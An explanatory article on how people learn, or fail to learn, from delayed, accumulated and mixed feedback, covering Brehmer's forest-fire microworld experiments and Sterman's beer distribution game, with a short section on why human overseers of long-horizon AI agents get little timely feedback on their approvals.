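# Learning from delayed consequences in dynamic decision tasks, and what it implies for overseeing AI agents

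## Dynamic decision tasks and the ways feedback arrives late

In dynamic decision making, a person tries to control a system that keeps changing while they act. Fire chiefs do this, as do managers who order goods that take a month to arrive. In experiments that began in the 1980s, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer and the management scholar John Sterman found that people control such systems badly, and often don't get much better, when the consequences of their choices come late, accumulate or mix with the consequences of other choices. These experiments bear on the general question of when a person can learn good judgement from seeing results.

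Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of intuition and Gary Klein for studying experts whose intuition works, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The environment must be regular, so that some cues reliably go with later events, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses who sense that an infant is falling ill meet both conditions, but experts who forecast politics many years ahead do not, because the regularities they would need are missing. Robin Hogarth had drawn a related distinction in 2001 between kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful and ties outcomes to the right actions, and wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or absent. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015),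 in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the case of an early twentieth-century New York physician who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before they had other symptoms. His diagnoses always proved right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

### What makes a task dynamic

Brehmer and Allard gave a widely used definition of dynamic decision tasks in 1991. *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, by Brehmer and Elg, illustrates it with a fire chief fighting a forest fire. The task requires a series of decisions that depend on one another, so a unit sent to the north of the forest cannot work in the south at the same time. The state of the task changes both by itself, as the wind spreads the fire, and because of what the chief does. The chief must also decide in real time, as the fire develops, even without being ready.

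Dynamic tasks differ from the one-off judgements that psychologists had long studied. In an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and judged each patient psychotic or neurotic. A wrong answer on one profile did not change the next profile. In a fire, however, a poor first order from the chief leads to a larger fire, which makes the second decision harder.

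Ward Edwards's older definition, from 1962, does not require a task to run in real time, and Sterman's simulated firms change only when the player makes a move. Hsiao and Richardson, in *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, reviewed 33 experiments and found only one that had formally compared a real-time task with one that paused for each decision. Running in real time made no difference to performance in that experiment, though they suspect that the task's delays were severe enough to hide its effect. The broader meaning, a series of dependent decisions in a system that changes both by itself and because of them, covers both designs.

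Most of the evidence comes from microworlds, which are computer simulations of a system, such as a forest fire or a firm, that participants control. Brehmer and Nählinder used one called NEWFIRE in *Achieving what cannot be done* (2004). The participant sees a forest of 324 squares, which turn red as they catch fire, and directs eight fire-fighting units with a mouse. In one of their experiments, each student fought 28 fires in about an hour and a half, far more practice than a real fire chief gets in that time. Microworlds also let researchers start fires on demand, give every participant the same ones, lengthen a single delay, and calculate what the participant should have done, which they could not do with real fires.

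A microworld also helps researchers separate the two conditions. Its fixed rules make the environment regular, apart from some random wind. If people still fail to learn, the feedback is the more likely cause. Hogarth and colleagues point out that even a changing environment can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change from experience, as they do with the seasons. In using microworlds, researchers give up some assurance of external validity, the degree to which a laboratory result holds for other people, tasks and settings.

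### A shower that warms late

*To Shower or Not to Shower* (Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues, 1994) simulates a bather adjusting the temperature of a shower. Cold water at 10 degrees Celsius flows at a steady 15 litres a minute. A hot tap adds up to 30 litres a minute at 70 degrees, and each change in temperature takes about four seconds to reach the shower head. The bather wants 25 degrees, which on these figures requires the hot tap to be one sixth open. She feels cold, opens the tap, notices no change and opens it further. Then the water from her first turn reaches her, followed by hotter water from her second.

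She turns the tap because she is uncomfortable, which changes the temperature, and she responds to the new temperature with her next action. This is a feedback loop, in which each decision changes the conditions for the next one. It is a balancing loop because each turn of the tap is meant to shrink the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. Other loops are reinforcing. For example, customers who recommend a product bring in new customers, who then recommend it too.

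"Feedback" has a second sense, which is easy to confuse with a feedback loop. Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a decision, without an explanation of why. The bather's outcome feedback is the water temperature she feels, and from that alone she cannot tell how long the pipe is or whether somebody has just started the washing machine.

Suppose she has also left the plug in the bath beneath her. The water around her feet is then a stock, a quantity that accumulates, and the shower and the overflow are flows, the rates at which it fills and drains. The hot water still in the pipe is her supply line, the result of actions she has taken whose effects are still to come. A bather who keeps turning the tap as if the pipe were empty is making the kind of mistake Sterman called misperception of feedback. He meant acting on a mental model (a person's own picture of how a system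 works) that leaves out feedback loops, delays, accumulations or nonlinearities (effects out of proportion to their causes).

How much harm the pipe does depends on how hard the bather reacts. The mathematician Chris Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, puts the matter in one line:

$$\frac{dT(t)}{dt} = -k\,T(t-d)$$

Here $T$ is the gap between the water temperature she feels and the one she wants, $d$ is the delay in seconds, and $k$ is the strength of her reaction. The temperature changes in proportion to the gap she felt $d$ seconds ago, and the minus sign means that she turns the tap the right way. The product $kd$ determines whether and how the temperature settles. Below $1/e$, about 0.37, it approaches the target smoothly. Between that value and $\pi/2$, about 1.57, it swings above and below the target but eventually settles, while above $\pi/2$ it never does.

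A bather with $k = 0.2$ turns the tap fast enough to change the temperature by 0.2 degrees a second for each degree that the water feels too hot or too cold. If the delay is one second, $kd$ is 0.2 and she has no trouble. At four seconds it is 0.8, and she gets some hot and cold spells before the water becomes comfortable. At ten seconds it is 2, and she alternately scalds and freezes for as long as she keeps adjusting the tap this way. She follows the same rule with all three delays, always turning the tap in the direction that should correct what she feels. Turning it more slowly would solve the problem, but she cannot tell that from what she feels in the first ten seconds.

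### Late, accumulated and mixed results

The shower contains three separate obstacles to learning, and a good part of the experimental work consists in pulling them apart.

Delayed results make control unstable, and they also reduce the number of lessons a person gets. Someone who waits a month for each result gets twelve a year. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, cites a 1988 study of how long firms took to halve the defects that a process generated. Simple processes with short cycles, such as reducing operator error in a workshop, took as little as a few months, while product development took several years or more. Delay is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because product development is also harder, but slow cycles leave fewer chances to test and discard ideas.

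Feedback can mislead when results accumulate. A bath keeps filling after the bather turns down the tap, as long as water flows in faster than it drains. If she judged her action by the water level, she would conclude that turning down the tap had failed, or even made matters worse. The level reflects all the past flows, and her latest decision may account for only a small part of it.

The results of one action also mix with those of others. Morecroft and colleagues added a second shower that draws on the same hot water, with 60 litres a minute for the two. In the special case where both bathers want the same temperature and react identically, each shower behaves as if it were alone. When both taps are at one sixth, both bathers have the 25 degrees they want. If one bather then opens the tap to one third, the other's water drops to about 21 degrees by the model's equations. A bather who had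 moved their own tap just before the drop would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that this had cooled the water. Working out which of many earlier actions produced a later result is the problem of credit assignment. Sterman notes that people make it harder because they tend to assume that an event has a single cause, and often stop looking once they have found one that would suffice.

Delay can mix the effects of different actions even when only one person is acting. If the water takes ten seconds to arrive and someone adjusts the tap every two seconds, the effects of five adjustments are on their way at once. This is one reason to study the obstacles in a microworld, where an experimenter can lengthen the delay and keep everything else the same.

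### Dead time, time constants and reporting delays

"Delay" can mean three things. Dead time is the interval between giving an order and the start of its execution. A time constant is the time a process takes to act once it has begun, such as the time a fire unit needs to travel to a fire and put it out. A reporting delay, which Brehmer and Elg call an information delay, is the interval between a change in the system and when the decision maker hears of it.

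These delays look alike to the person in charge, because each puts time between the decision and news of the result. Suppose a fire chief sends out a unit at noon and hears at 12:30 that the fire is out. The crew may have taken most of the half hour to get moving, or they may have left at once and spent it driving and fighting the fire. Or they may have put the fire out by 12:05, and the message took 25 minutes to arrive. If the time went on getting ready or driving, the fire was still growing, and the chief should have sent as many units as it would need when they arrived, which may be more than it needed at noon. If the message was slow, a second unit sent at 12:10 was wasted. To choose between these policies, the chief has to know where the time goes as well as how long the wait is.

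In NEWFIRE, participants can see the time constant because they watch the units move slowly across the map, but they have to infer dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest this may be why participants in Brehmer's earlier experiments coped better with time constants than with the other two kinds of delay.

### What counts as doing badly

Five burnt squares of forest may be a good result or a poor one, depending on where the fire began and how the wind blew. Researchers therefore compare participants with a benchmark, the result that an optimal rule or a simple fixed rule would get on the same task. They usually find it by calculation or by running the simulation with the rule making the decisions. When Brehmer and Elg had their program work out the best deployment of units, they allowed 2.5 seconds for each mouse command, so that the benchmark did not assume commands faster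 than a person could give.

A benchmark can also miss inefficiency that doesn't affect the outcome it measures. Brehmer and Nählinder calculated that if the units waited at their base until a fire started and then received correct orders, the loss would be one square for a nearby fire and four for a distant one. Their ten students lost one square to nearby fires and 5.7 to distant ones. They matched the benchmark on nearby fires, but sent an average of 3.2 units when one would have been enough.

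The choice between an optimal and a simple benchmark changes what a bad score means. An optimal rule may require full knowledge of the equations and a lot of computing, so almost anyone will fall short of it. In the beer distribution game, a supply-chain exercise that Sterman made famous, players' average costs are ten times the optimum. Much better results were possible, but a person at the table may not have been able to work out how to get them. A simple rule is easier to beat. For the shower, it might be "turn the tap a little, then wait ten seconds". If the rule uses only what the player could see, a player who does worse than the rule had the information needed to match it but used it less well. Similarly, simple formulas, each fitted to the past judgements of one of the 29 clinicians, almost always beat that clinician on new cases. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to inconsistency,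 because people, unlike formulas, judge the same case differently on different days.

*How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 studies, reports that results fall further below the optimum as tasks grow more complex. People may be using their information worse in the harder tasks, or the optimal rule may be exploiting complexity that no person could. Running a simple rule on the same tasks would help to tell these explanations apart.

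No benchmark measures understanding, either. In nearly all the experiments that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed, practice improved performance, but in some, players could explain the system no better afterwards, and occasionally explained it worse. So a person can improve with practice, remain far below the optimum and still not know why the system behaves as it does.

### Approving work before its effects are visible

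An overseer, a person who approves, rates or corrects an AI agent's actions, faces much the same difficulty with a long-horizon agent, one that carries out many linked steps over hours, days or longer. Suppose an agent is rebuilding a company's billing software and asks permission to change how it stores customer records. The overseer can see within minutes whether the software passes its tests. If the change was a mistake, wrong invoices may reveal it only months later, and by then the agent has made hundreds of other changes that could equally explain them. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals in a comparable position, whose confidence rests on ample feedback about short-term tasks while the feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Even after a thousand approvals, an overseer may have had hardly any feedback on whether they were sound, despite seeing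 test results each time. Participants in the experiments act for themselves, whereas an overseer judges another's actions, so applying the findings to oversight requires inference.

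## Delays in Brehmer's forest-fire experiments

Brehmer (1989) pointed out in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* that in some industrial processes, the effects of a control action may not show until hours later. According to Bjurström and Bakken (2022) in *Dynamic Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, he concluded in a 1992 review that delays and side effects are so common that we should expect people in charge of complex systems to do worse than the optimum. His fire experiments dealt with the narrower question of which delays people can cope with, and how they do it.

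### How NEWFIRE works

NEWFIRE shows a forest as a map of 18 by 18 squares, usually with a base in the middle and the eight firefighting units around it. At first nothing burns, but then one square turns red and the fire spreads downwind at a speed that depends on the strength of the wind. A spotter plane reports the fire's position accurately and at once. To give an order, the participant clicks on a unit and then on the square where it should go. The unit travels one square each time the screen updates. When it arrives, it spends one update getting ready, fights the fire until the square turns black, and then spends another update packing up. Panels beside the map show the units' messages, the latest orders and the wind. The trial ends when the fire is out, the base has burnt or the whole forest has gone.

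A second unit in the same square doesn't put the fire out any faster, so a fire that covers four squares needs four units, one in each square. The fire keeps spreading while the units travel. In the first experiment Brehmer and Nählinder reported, the screen updated every 20 seconds, so a unit five squares from a new fire needed 100 seconds to get there and another 20 to get ready. The participant saw a single red square when giving the order, but had to send four units, each to a square that would be burning by the time the unit arrived. A fire one or two squares away needed only one unit.

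### Visible delays and hidden ones

Brehmer's earlier experiments, some of them on a similar simulation called DESSY, showed that delay harms performance. In a 1990 experiment, groups that fought fires with a delay built into the task did worse than groups without one. In 1991 Brehmer and Allard also varied how effective the fire-fighting units were. According to Hsiao and Richardson, Brehmer and Allard recorded the forest lost, how long people took to decide, what information they looked at and how far they delegated decisions.

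According to Brehmer and Nählinder, participants in the earlier experiments soon learned to cope with the visible time constants by sending many units quickly, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports, which they had to infer. For example, a late report can leave a unit idle because the participant doesn't know it has put out its fire.

The evidence on whether people noticed the hidden delays is indirect and mixed. In the 1990 experiment, they took longer to make decisions when there was a delay, so they may have sensed that something was wrong. In Brehmer and Allard's experiment, delay changed neither the time they took nor the information they used. In 1995 Brehmer told participants about the delay before they began, but Hsiao and Richardson report that this did not improve their performance. This suggests that overlooking the delay was not the only reason people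 did poorly. Someone who knows that reports are late still has to work out where the units are now and what to order next.

One way to deal with late reports is to let the units at the fire decide for themselves, since they can see it. Brehmer and Allard's participants could delegate decisions in this way, but they did not do so appropriately when the task contained delays. Practice changed which information they looked at but not how they delegated.

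Central control sometimes works better than delegation. In a 1995 experiment, Brehmer and Svenmarck found that teams under a commander with complete information did better than teams whose members were all connected to one another, though the difference was smaller than they had expected. Bjurström and Bakken, however, describe experiments by Brehmer in which simulated fire-fighters worked more efficiently without specific orders. A commander's advantage is seeing the overall picture, and a reporting delay makes that picture out of date. Participants therefore held on to decisions when central control had lost some of its value.

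### Moving the units before the fire

People may have succeeded with time constants because they learned how fast the fire and the units move and judged from that how many units to send, or because they sent whatever units they had. To find out which, Brehmer and Nählinder compared fires that needed different numbers of units.

Ten students each completed 28 trials. In eight, the fire was close and needed one unit, and in another eight it was distant and needed four. The other 12 trials made it harder to guess where the next fire would start. In seven of those 12, a second fire broke out 70 to 100 seconds after the first, which gave the students a reason to keep some units back.

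The students sent an average of 4.2 units to the distant fires, only about one more than to the close ones, which needed a single unit. Sending about four to the distant fires would have shown good judgement only if the units had still been waiting around the base, since four was the right number from there. But each trial began with 40 seconds in which nothing burned, and the students used this time to move their units around the forest. They gave about 15 commands, and moving a unit takes two, so nearly all eight units had left their places before the fire started.

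This prepositioning should have let the students send fewer units to distant fires and save some forest. All the test fires started on the map's diagonals, so a single unit sent far enough out along the right diagonal could have reached either kind. But the students still sent about four units and did worse on distant fires than the benchmark for units that had waited at the base. Brehmer and Nählinder suspect that the students had trouble predicting where the fire would spread as well as how fast.

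Even so, the students hardly ever lost control. The base burned in two of the 280 trials (0.7%). The students did worst on the first seven fires and showed no reliable improvement after the next seven.

### Keeping the units at the base

Because of the prepositioning, the first experiment could not show whether people had learned the time constants. In the second, Brehmer and Nählinder forbade participants to move any unit until a fire had started. Forty students fought 20 fires each, on a screen that updated every ten seconds and displayed a running cost. For each update, a unit cost nothing while idle, one money unit while waiting for the fire to arrive, two while moving, and four while fighting it. Their instructions were to put out each fire as quickly and cheaply as possible.

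In the first update after a fire broke out, the students sent no more units to fires that needed four than to fires that needed one. They learned to respond fast and in force. The average number of units they sent in that first period rose from 1.6 in the first five fires to 2.5 in the last five, for both kinds of fire. Perfect judgement would also have produced an average of 2.5, since half of the test fires needed one unit and half needed four, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the students had mastered the timing.

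The students who lost the least forest hadn't mastered it either. They sent more units in the first period than those who lost the most, but they did so for both kinds of fire. Students also didn't learn faster when the forest was more predictable. Their improvement followed the same course whether the wind and the units' starting positions varied at random or stayed the same.

The measure has a weakness, though, because ten seconds may be too short to order four units. Brehmer and Elg allowed 2.5 seconds for each mouse command. If that covers one click and an order takes two, a student working at that pace could send only two units in the first period. Some may have sent the rest to distant fires in the next period. But a limit on speed can't explain why students sent just as many units to the fires that needed only one unit.

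The base burned in 84 of the 800 trials, about 11%, compared with 0.7% in the first experiment. Brehmer and Nählinder take the difference as evidence of how much prepositioning helps. They are probably right about the direction, but the comparison is rough because the second experiment used different students, a faster clock and instructions that encouraged sparing use of units. They defend the comparison by reporting that difficult two-fire trials made up 43% of the first experiment and 35% of the second. But their description of the design gives only seven two-fire trials out of 28 in the first experiment, which is 25%. The 43% figure matches the share of all 12 extra trials, five of which had a single fire. The second experiment therefore had a larger share of difficult trials, which may account for some of the extra losses.

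The difference in forest lost between the two experiments mostly reflects the difference in burnt bases. In the last block of trials, the average loss was two squares in the first experiment and 38 in the second (34 in the paper's discussion). In the second experiment, Brehmer and Nählinder counted all 324 squares as lost whenever the base burned, while in the first they left such trials out. At the overall rate of base losses, that scoring rule alone adds 34 squares to the average. A cleaner test would give the same students the same fires, with and without permission to move early.

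### Better safe than sorry

A year later Brehmer and Elg made the timing easier to learn. Their 46 students from Uppsala fought fires that they knew would need either one unit or two, and gave only the opening orders. The program then stopped the trial and displayed "good" if the orders were the best possible. If they weren't, the student had to watch the correct solution play out before going on. This was close to what Hogarth called a kind learning environment, since the feedback was immediate and accurate and included a demonstration. After 60 fires with this feedback, the students fought 30 more without it.

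For one group, 80% of the learning fires needed two units, and for the other, 80% needed one. Brehmer and Elg wanted to know whether people would rely on how often each answer had been right and ignore the timing. They had some reason to expect it, since Brehmer had heard fire chiefs remark that most fires are alike. In the test, half of the fires needed one unit and half needed two, so anyone who had learned the timing would have done equally well after either kind of training. The students made these errors:

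| Fires during learning | Sent two units when one was enough | Sent one unit when two were needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mostly two-unit fires | 49% | 8% |
| Mostly one-unit fires | 16% | 27% |

The mix of fires in training clearly affected what people did later, but Brehmer and Elg put more weight on a rule they call "better safe than sorry". A student unsure whether a fire needs one unit or two would do well to send two, because two units will always put out a one-unit fire, even if one of them wasn't needed, while one unit will lose control of a two-unit fire.

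The table only partly supports this. Averaged over the two groups, students sent too many units to about 33% of the one-unit fires and too few to about 18% of the two-unit fires, which fits a cautious rule. But the group that had trained mostly on one-unit fires made the dangerous error of sending too few units more often than the safe error of sending too many. Caution and habit both seem to have influenced the students' choices, but they don't fully explain the results, because the students had also learned something about the timing. The first group sent the right number of units to about 72% of the test fires and the second to about 79%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

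More surprisingly, the students did not measurably improve over the 60 learning fires. Either they learned all they were going to almost immediately, or the corrections taught them nothing. They got feedback on each decision right away, so a reporting delay can't explain this. They had to estimate how far a fire would spread while a unit was on its way, and this remained hard even with a prompt correction after every mistake.

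### What the workaround costs

Brehmer thinks people in these experiments found a way to reach their goal without learning the timing. Prepositioning units makes distant fires more like close ones, and sending plenty of units makes the exact number matter less. Brehmer and Nählinder note that cities do something similar when they require fire stations to be within a set number of minutes of any fire. They do not determine whether the students were unable to learn the time constants or were satisfied with what they could achieve without them. They suggest that the quantities may have been harder to handle than the dynamics.

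On this reading, people coped better with visible delays (time constants) than with hidden ones, apparently because a crude rule was good enough and not because watching the units move had taught them how many to send. The same rule may be less useful against a reporting delay, because a chief who has sent every unit still has to know when each one is free again. Brehmer and Nählinder did not test this, as neither of their experiments included dead time or late reports.

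The workaround wastes resources. At the prices in the second experiment, a unit that travels five squares and then waits ten updates for a fire costs 20 money units, while one left at the base costs nothing. The waiting unit is also unavailable if a second fire starts elsewhere. Because the workaround succeeds, it gives people little reason to improve. In the first experiment, a student who judged their orders for close fires by how much forest burnt would have found nothing to correct, even though they had sent more units than they needed.

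All three experiments used students, who had at most a few hours to learn the task. The first had only ten, so replacing a few of them could have noticeably changed its averages. The failure to match units to fires is better supported, because it recurred among the 40 students in the second experiment and, in a milder form, among the 46 in the follow-up. We would need studies of experienced commanders to learn whether years of work on real fires would remove this failure.

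The rule of responding fast and in force also depends on the fact that a fire can't be put out too much. An extra unit costs money, but a chief who overreacts doesn't have to correct an opposite error afterwards, as a bather who overadjusts the delayed shower does.

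## Orders forgotten in the beer distribution game

A manager who orders too much has to correct the error later, unlike a fire chief who sends too many units. The surplus arrives after some weeks, and the manager pays to store it and stops ordering until it has sold. This leaves the supplier with surplus stock too. MIT developed the beer distribution game, a board game about this problem, to introduce management students to economic dynamics. By 1987, thousands of people had played it, from high-school students to chief executives.

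### Four positions in a chain

Each team of four runs the supply chain of one brewery. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Pennies stand for cases of beer, and players pass their orders along on slips of paper. Every week a player receives a delivery, fills the incoming order as far as the stock allows, and decides how much to order. Unfilled orders become a backlog, which the player still has to ship when more beer arrives. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case of backlog costs $1.00. The team tries to minimize its total cost.

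An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and be filled, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. If the supplier has run out, the wait is longer, and the player who placed the order doesn't know by how much. Only the factory's delay is fixed, at three weeks, because it can brew any amount.

Everyone starts with 12 cases in stock and four cases at each step of the delivery route. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on. The players don't know this in advance, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The rules forbid players to discuss their plans, although they sit at the same board and can glance at one another's piles of pennies.

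### Costs ten times the benchmark

For *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) collected 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players kept their records by hand, and he discarded the games with too many accounting errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. They were students at MIT's business school and executives, some of them senior managers at a large computer firm. The discarded games tended to have slightly wilder swings and higher costs, so the remaining ones probably make people look a little better at the game than they were.

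The game is too complex for anyone to calculate perfect play, so Sterman made a benchmark by having a computer play all four positions with a simple ordering rule and searching for the settings that gave the lowest cost. The computer had only the information available to a player in the same position, but Sterman tuned its settings on the same game the players faced, an advantage they lacked. The benchmark team spent $204, while the human teams spent an average of $2,028.

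| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest weekly order (average, cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Average cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Customers raised their weekly order once, by four cases. By the time this change reached the factory, orders there had risen by 28 cases, seven times as much. This increase in order swings from one stage of a supply chain to the next is called the bullwhip effect. The swings followed the same pattern in nearly every game. Stocks ran down, first at the retailer and then further up the chain, and players ordered more and more. The backlog peaked at an average of 35 cases, usually between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, stocks rose to a peak that averaged 40 cases, and orders collapsed.

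After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought each week. Most drew a large wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell to 12 or fewer. They blamed this imagined wave for their results, and many said that they needed better forecasts. Some refused to believe the real figures.

Their mistake was partly reasonable. A factory manager who receives orders for 4 cases, then 20, then 5 does face large swings in demand, and can't see that customers didn't cause them. But a better forecast of customer demand would have done little to help a player who was ordering the same beer several times. Outcome feedback therefore led these players to look for the cause in customer demand rather than in their own orders. Each team played only once, so the results don't show whether practice would have corrected the mistake.

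### The ordering rule

Sterman suggested that anyone in charge of a stock has three reasons to order: to replace what leaves, to bring the stock to the desired level, and to keep enough on its way. He wrote this as a rule:

$$\text{order} = \hat{L} + a\,(S^* - S) + a_{SL}\,(SL^* - SL)$$

$\hat{L}$ is the expected loss, meaning the number of cases the player expects the next customer down the chain to order. $S$ is the player's stock minus any backlog, and $S^*$ is the stock the player wants. $SL$ is the supply line, the beer the player has ordered but not yet received, and $SL^*$ is the supply line the player wants. The number $a$ is the share of the gap between $S^*$ and $S$ that the player tries to close each week, and $a_{SL}$ is the corresponding share for the supply line. If the result is negative, the player orders nothing.

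If $b$ stands for $a_{SL}/a$, and $S'$ for $S^* + b\,SL^*$, the rule becomes shorter:

$$\text{order} = \hat{L} + a\,(S' - S - b\,SL)$$

$b$ is the weight the player gives to a case on its way, compared with a case in the storeroom. The two count equally when $b = 1$, and the player forgets an order until it arrives when $b = 0$. Sterman compares a player who forgets orders this way to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because he is still hungry.

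### One manager with and without a memory for orders

Suppose a manager has 12 cases in stock and wants to keep 12. Deliveries take four weeks, and the supplier never runs out. Customers have been buying four cases a week, but in week 1 they start buying eight, and the manager expects them to keep buying eight. She corrects the whole gap every week, so $a = 1$.

When she is about to order, the orders from the previous three weeks are still on their way. To receive eight cases every week, she needs $3 \times 8 = 24$ cases on the way at that moment. $S'$ is therefore $12 + 24 = 36$ if she counts the supply line in full, and 12 if she ignores it.

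In week 1 four cases arrive and eight leave, so her stock falls to 8, and she has 12 cases on the way. She orders $8 + (36 - 8 - 12) = 24$ if she counts both the stock and the cases on the way, but $8 + (12 - 8) = 12$ if she counts only the stock. The table shows what happens next, with negative numbers for a backlog.

| Week | Order, $b = 1$ | Stock, $b = 1$ | Order, $b = 0$ | Stock, $b = 0$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
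| 1 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 24 | −4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| 9 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 52 |

Her stock is the same in both cases for the first four weeks, because she is still receiving beer she ordered before demand rose. Deliveries fall short of sales by four cases a week for four weeks, so she needs 16 extra cases. With $b = 1$, she orders those 16 once, and her stock is back at 12 in week 5. With $b = 0$, she orders for the shortage again every week she sees it. Her orders exceed sales by 4, 8, 12, 16, 12 and 4 cases, a total of 56. That is 40 more than she needed, so her stock peaks at 52 rather than 12.

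The largest single order is 24 cases either way, so someone who saw only that order could not tell good management from bad. The forgetful manager's mistake is to keep ordering after she has ordered enough.

She then orders nothing for eight weeks. By week 15 her stock has fallen to 12, which looks perfect, but she has no beer on the way. She runs short again, by as much as 12 cases, and again orders too much, until she has 76 cases in stock. From then on the cycle repeats every 18 weeks, even though her customers keep buying eight cases a week.

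She could avoid most of this by reacting less strongly, even without counting the supply line. If $a$ is 0.25 and $b$ is still 0, her stock never goes above 18 cases and gradually settles at 12. As with the bather in the delayed shower, the combination of delay and strong reaction causes the trouble. With a four-week delay and no attention to the supply line, swings die out when $a$ is below about 0.445 and persist when it is above. A manager who counts the supply line in full can correct the whole gap at once, as Sterman's benchmark does with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1.

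Even a mild reaction causes problems for the supplier. With $a = 0.25$, the manager's orders rise to 12 cases a week while her customers are buying eight. Her supplier takes 12 as the new demand and orders more than 12 to catch up. In a chain of four people, each person reacts to a larger change than the one before, and anyone who runs out makes everyone below them wait longer, so a team can do badly even if no member reacts very strongly.

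### How much the players counted

Sterman estimated the rule separately for each of the 44 players. He chose the values of $a$, $b$, $S'$ and a fourth number that minimized the sum of squared differences between the rule's orders and the player's actual orders. The fourth number describes how quickly the player's forecast follows incoming orders. The fitted rules accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in players' orders, and for less than half of it in only six cases.

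On average, $b$ was 0.34 and $a$ was 0.26. Only five players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line, and nine counted none of it. For four others, $b$ had no meaning because they didn't respond to their stock at all.

The factory manager on the Grizzly team ignored the supply line and tried to correct 65% of the gap each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. The factory manager on the Suds team faced a worse shock, with the distributor's orders reaching 50 cases, but counted the whole supply line and corrected 35% of the gap. This factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's had.

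The rule's good fit doesn't show that people calculated anything like it, and Sterman didn't think they did. He presented it as a description of the pressures on them. He also tested it by using each player's estimated rule to place that player's orders. The resulting costs shared only 40% of their variation with the real ones and were about 5% lower on average. He attributes the saving to the rules' consistency, since players tended to change their orders from week to week for no clear reason.

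The figure of 0.34 may even be too high. Oliva and Gonçalves (2005), in *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, point out that Sterman did not allow $b$ to fall below zero. If many players' true values are near zero, chance errors can push the estimates up but not down, which raises the average. They also worry that estimating the forecast and the ordering rule together can distort both.

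They analysed 25 games played by first-year MBA students at Harvard, with two students in each position, and estimated one rule for all the players together. They assumed that players expected their next incoming order to equal the latest one. Overall, the supply line had no effect on orders. Only the factory managers took it into account, and they gave a case on the way about a fifth of the weight of a case in stock. The factory's fixed delay could explain this, since a player who knows when beer will arrive may find it easier to rely on. But Sterman's own estimates show the opposite pattern, with an average $b$ of about 0.25 for factories and 0.37 for everyone else. He had only ten usable factories, so neither pattern is secure. In both studies, most players gave the supply line far too little weight.

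### When players know the demand

Companies can have good reasons to amplify changes in demand. They may order in batches to save on delivery, buy ahead when prices are low, or ask for more than they need when a supplier is rationing. The game leaves out all three reasons, because small orders cost nothing extra, prices never change and each player has one supplier. But Sterman's players didn't know what customers would buy, so they could sensibly order more when a jump in sales might be the start of a trend.

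Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed this reason by telling 44 business students that customers would buy between zero and eight cases a week, with every number equally likely. They left this on the board throughout the game. Once players who know this have the right level of stock, they should order what the next customer down the chain has just ordered. If they all did so, orders would vary as much at the factory as at the shop.

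Orders varied more than customer demand, especially at the factories. The variance of orders (the average squared distance from their mean) was 10.7 for retailers and 58 for factories, while customer demand of this kind has a theoretical variance of about 6.7. All 44 students gave less weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received than to beer in stock, on average about an eighth as much. Orders swung less in an informal game with logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, but 15 of the 16 players analysed had the same bias.

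The students may not have been able to tell what was happening elsewhere in the chain. If a supplier runs out, beer stops arriving, and the player can't tell whether the order is late or too small. Croson and Donohue gave another 44 students a chart of everyone's stocks and backlogs, updated every week. With the chart, orders varied about half as much at the distributor and 37% less at the factory, but barely less at the retailer and wholesaler. Of the 44 students, 42 still gave the supply line too little weight.

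So the chart seems to have helped people near the factory understand the orders they received, but it didn't help anyone remember the orders they had placed. The experiment does not fully test whether people would count the supply line if they saw it, because the chart showed the beer in each storeroom but not the beer in transit. Players could use it to see why a delivery might be late, but they still had to work out how much was coming.

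### Four cases a week, every week

Croson, Donohue and colleagues, in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, made the problem about as easy as it can be. The experimenters publicly announced that customers would buy four cases every week, and the figure stayed on every screen. All the participants, mostly undergraduates, passed a quiz on it. They started with no stock and no backlog, with four cases already at every step of the route, and they had as long as they liked to decide. A team that ordered four cases every week would have paid nothing.

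No team managed it. The factory's highest weekly order averaged 215 cases across eight teams, excluding two extreme ones. In one of the excluded teams, the wholesaler ordered 30,000 cases in a single week. The median $b$ was 0.08.

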